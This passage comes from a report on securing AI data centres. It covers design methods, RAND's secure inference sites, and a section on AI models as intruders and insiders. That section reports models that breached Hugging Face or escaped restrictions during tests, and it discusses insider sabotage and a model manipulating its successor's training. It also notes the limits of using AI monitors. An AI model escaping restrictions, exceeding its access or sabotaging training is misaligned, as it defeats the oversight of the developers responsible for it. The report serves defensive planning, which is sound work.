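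As in vital area identification, past attacks have little influence on the result. But engineers at a nuclear plant usually have to guard equipment the plant cannot do without, whereas Comer and Young's approach can remove the target or the route to it. Removing a network connection, for example, stops every attack that would have used it, including those nobody has thought of. The approach should therefore work best before construction starts.

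The result still depends on which losses the plan aims to prevent. A site where service can be interrupted may suit an owner who mainly fears theft, but not a hospital that needs its AI system at all hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It describes sites for running finished models, with sealed-off sections, one-way data links, and mathematical checks on the design.

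RAND thinks owners could build such sites now with proven technology. That is more optimistic than its 2024 view of SL5, though training a model presents different problems from running one. The design is meant to keep models secret and unaltered, but RAND recommends it for emergency response, where keeping the service running could matter just as much.

The public record of Comer and Young's exercise is a six-slide presentation that does not list the losses the team started with or the constraints it reached, so outsiders cannot check whether another team would arrive at the same design. Comer and Young suggest the method let executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and they quote praise from unnamed executives, but they give no evidence for the comparison. They also say the work needs subject experts and a skilled facilitator. The idea is promising, but nobody has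 published a proper test of it.

### AI systems as intruders and insiders

An AI system could break into a site from outside, or misuse access that its developer has given it. Planners had considered AI systems as a threat before 2026. When Anthropic narrowed its list of insiders in May 2025, it was already concerned that models able to do AI research might commit sabotage inside the company. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues also count such models as insiders. They leave specific measures for a later version, noting that many defences against states would also work against a model.

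Incidents resembling this scenario later occurred. Besides the unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, other developers' models escaped their restrictions during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI tightened its models' network access and permissions and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI also began using automated monitors that watch its new Astra model for risky actions during training and testing and alert staff who can interrupt it.

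In November, Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay is meant to give researchers time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

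*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's changes: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a Critical threshold, so the evidence about Astra could have justified action without the breach. OpenAI says the two developments together made the work more urgent. The breach therefore seems to have affected how quickly the company acted on a danger it already knew about.

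Some defences work against both human thieves and AI models. A limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave applies whether a spy or the model itself is trying to copy the weights. Other defences need to change, because a company can't vet a model by checking its references, and the model may need access to sensitive systems to do its job. Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI-written experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. This may work poorly if the AI searching the records has the same faults as the model it is checking.

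The best-known cases in 2026 involved models that reached outside systems. A planner who prepared only for similar cases would concentrate on network connections and could miss a model that manipulates its successor's training without leaving the site, which is another danger Anthropic's policy covers.
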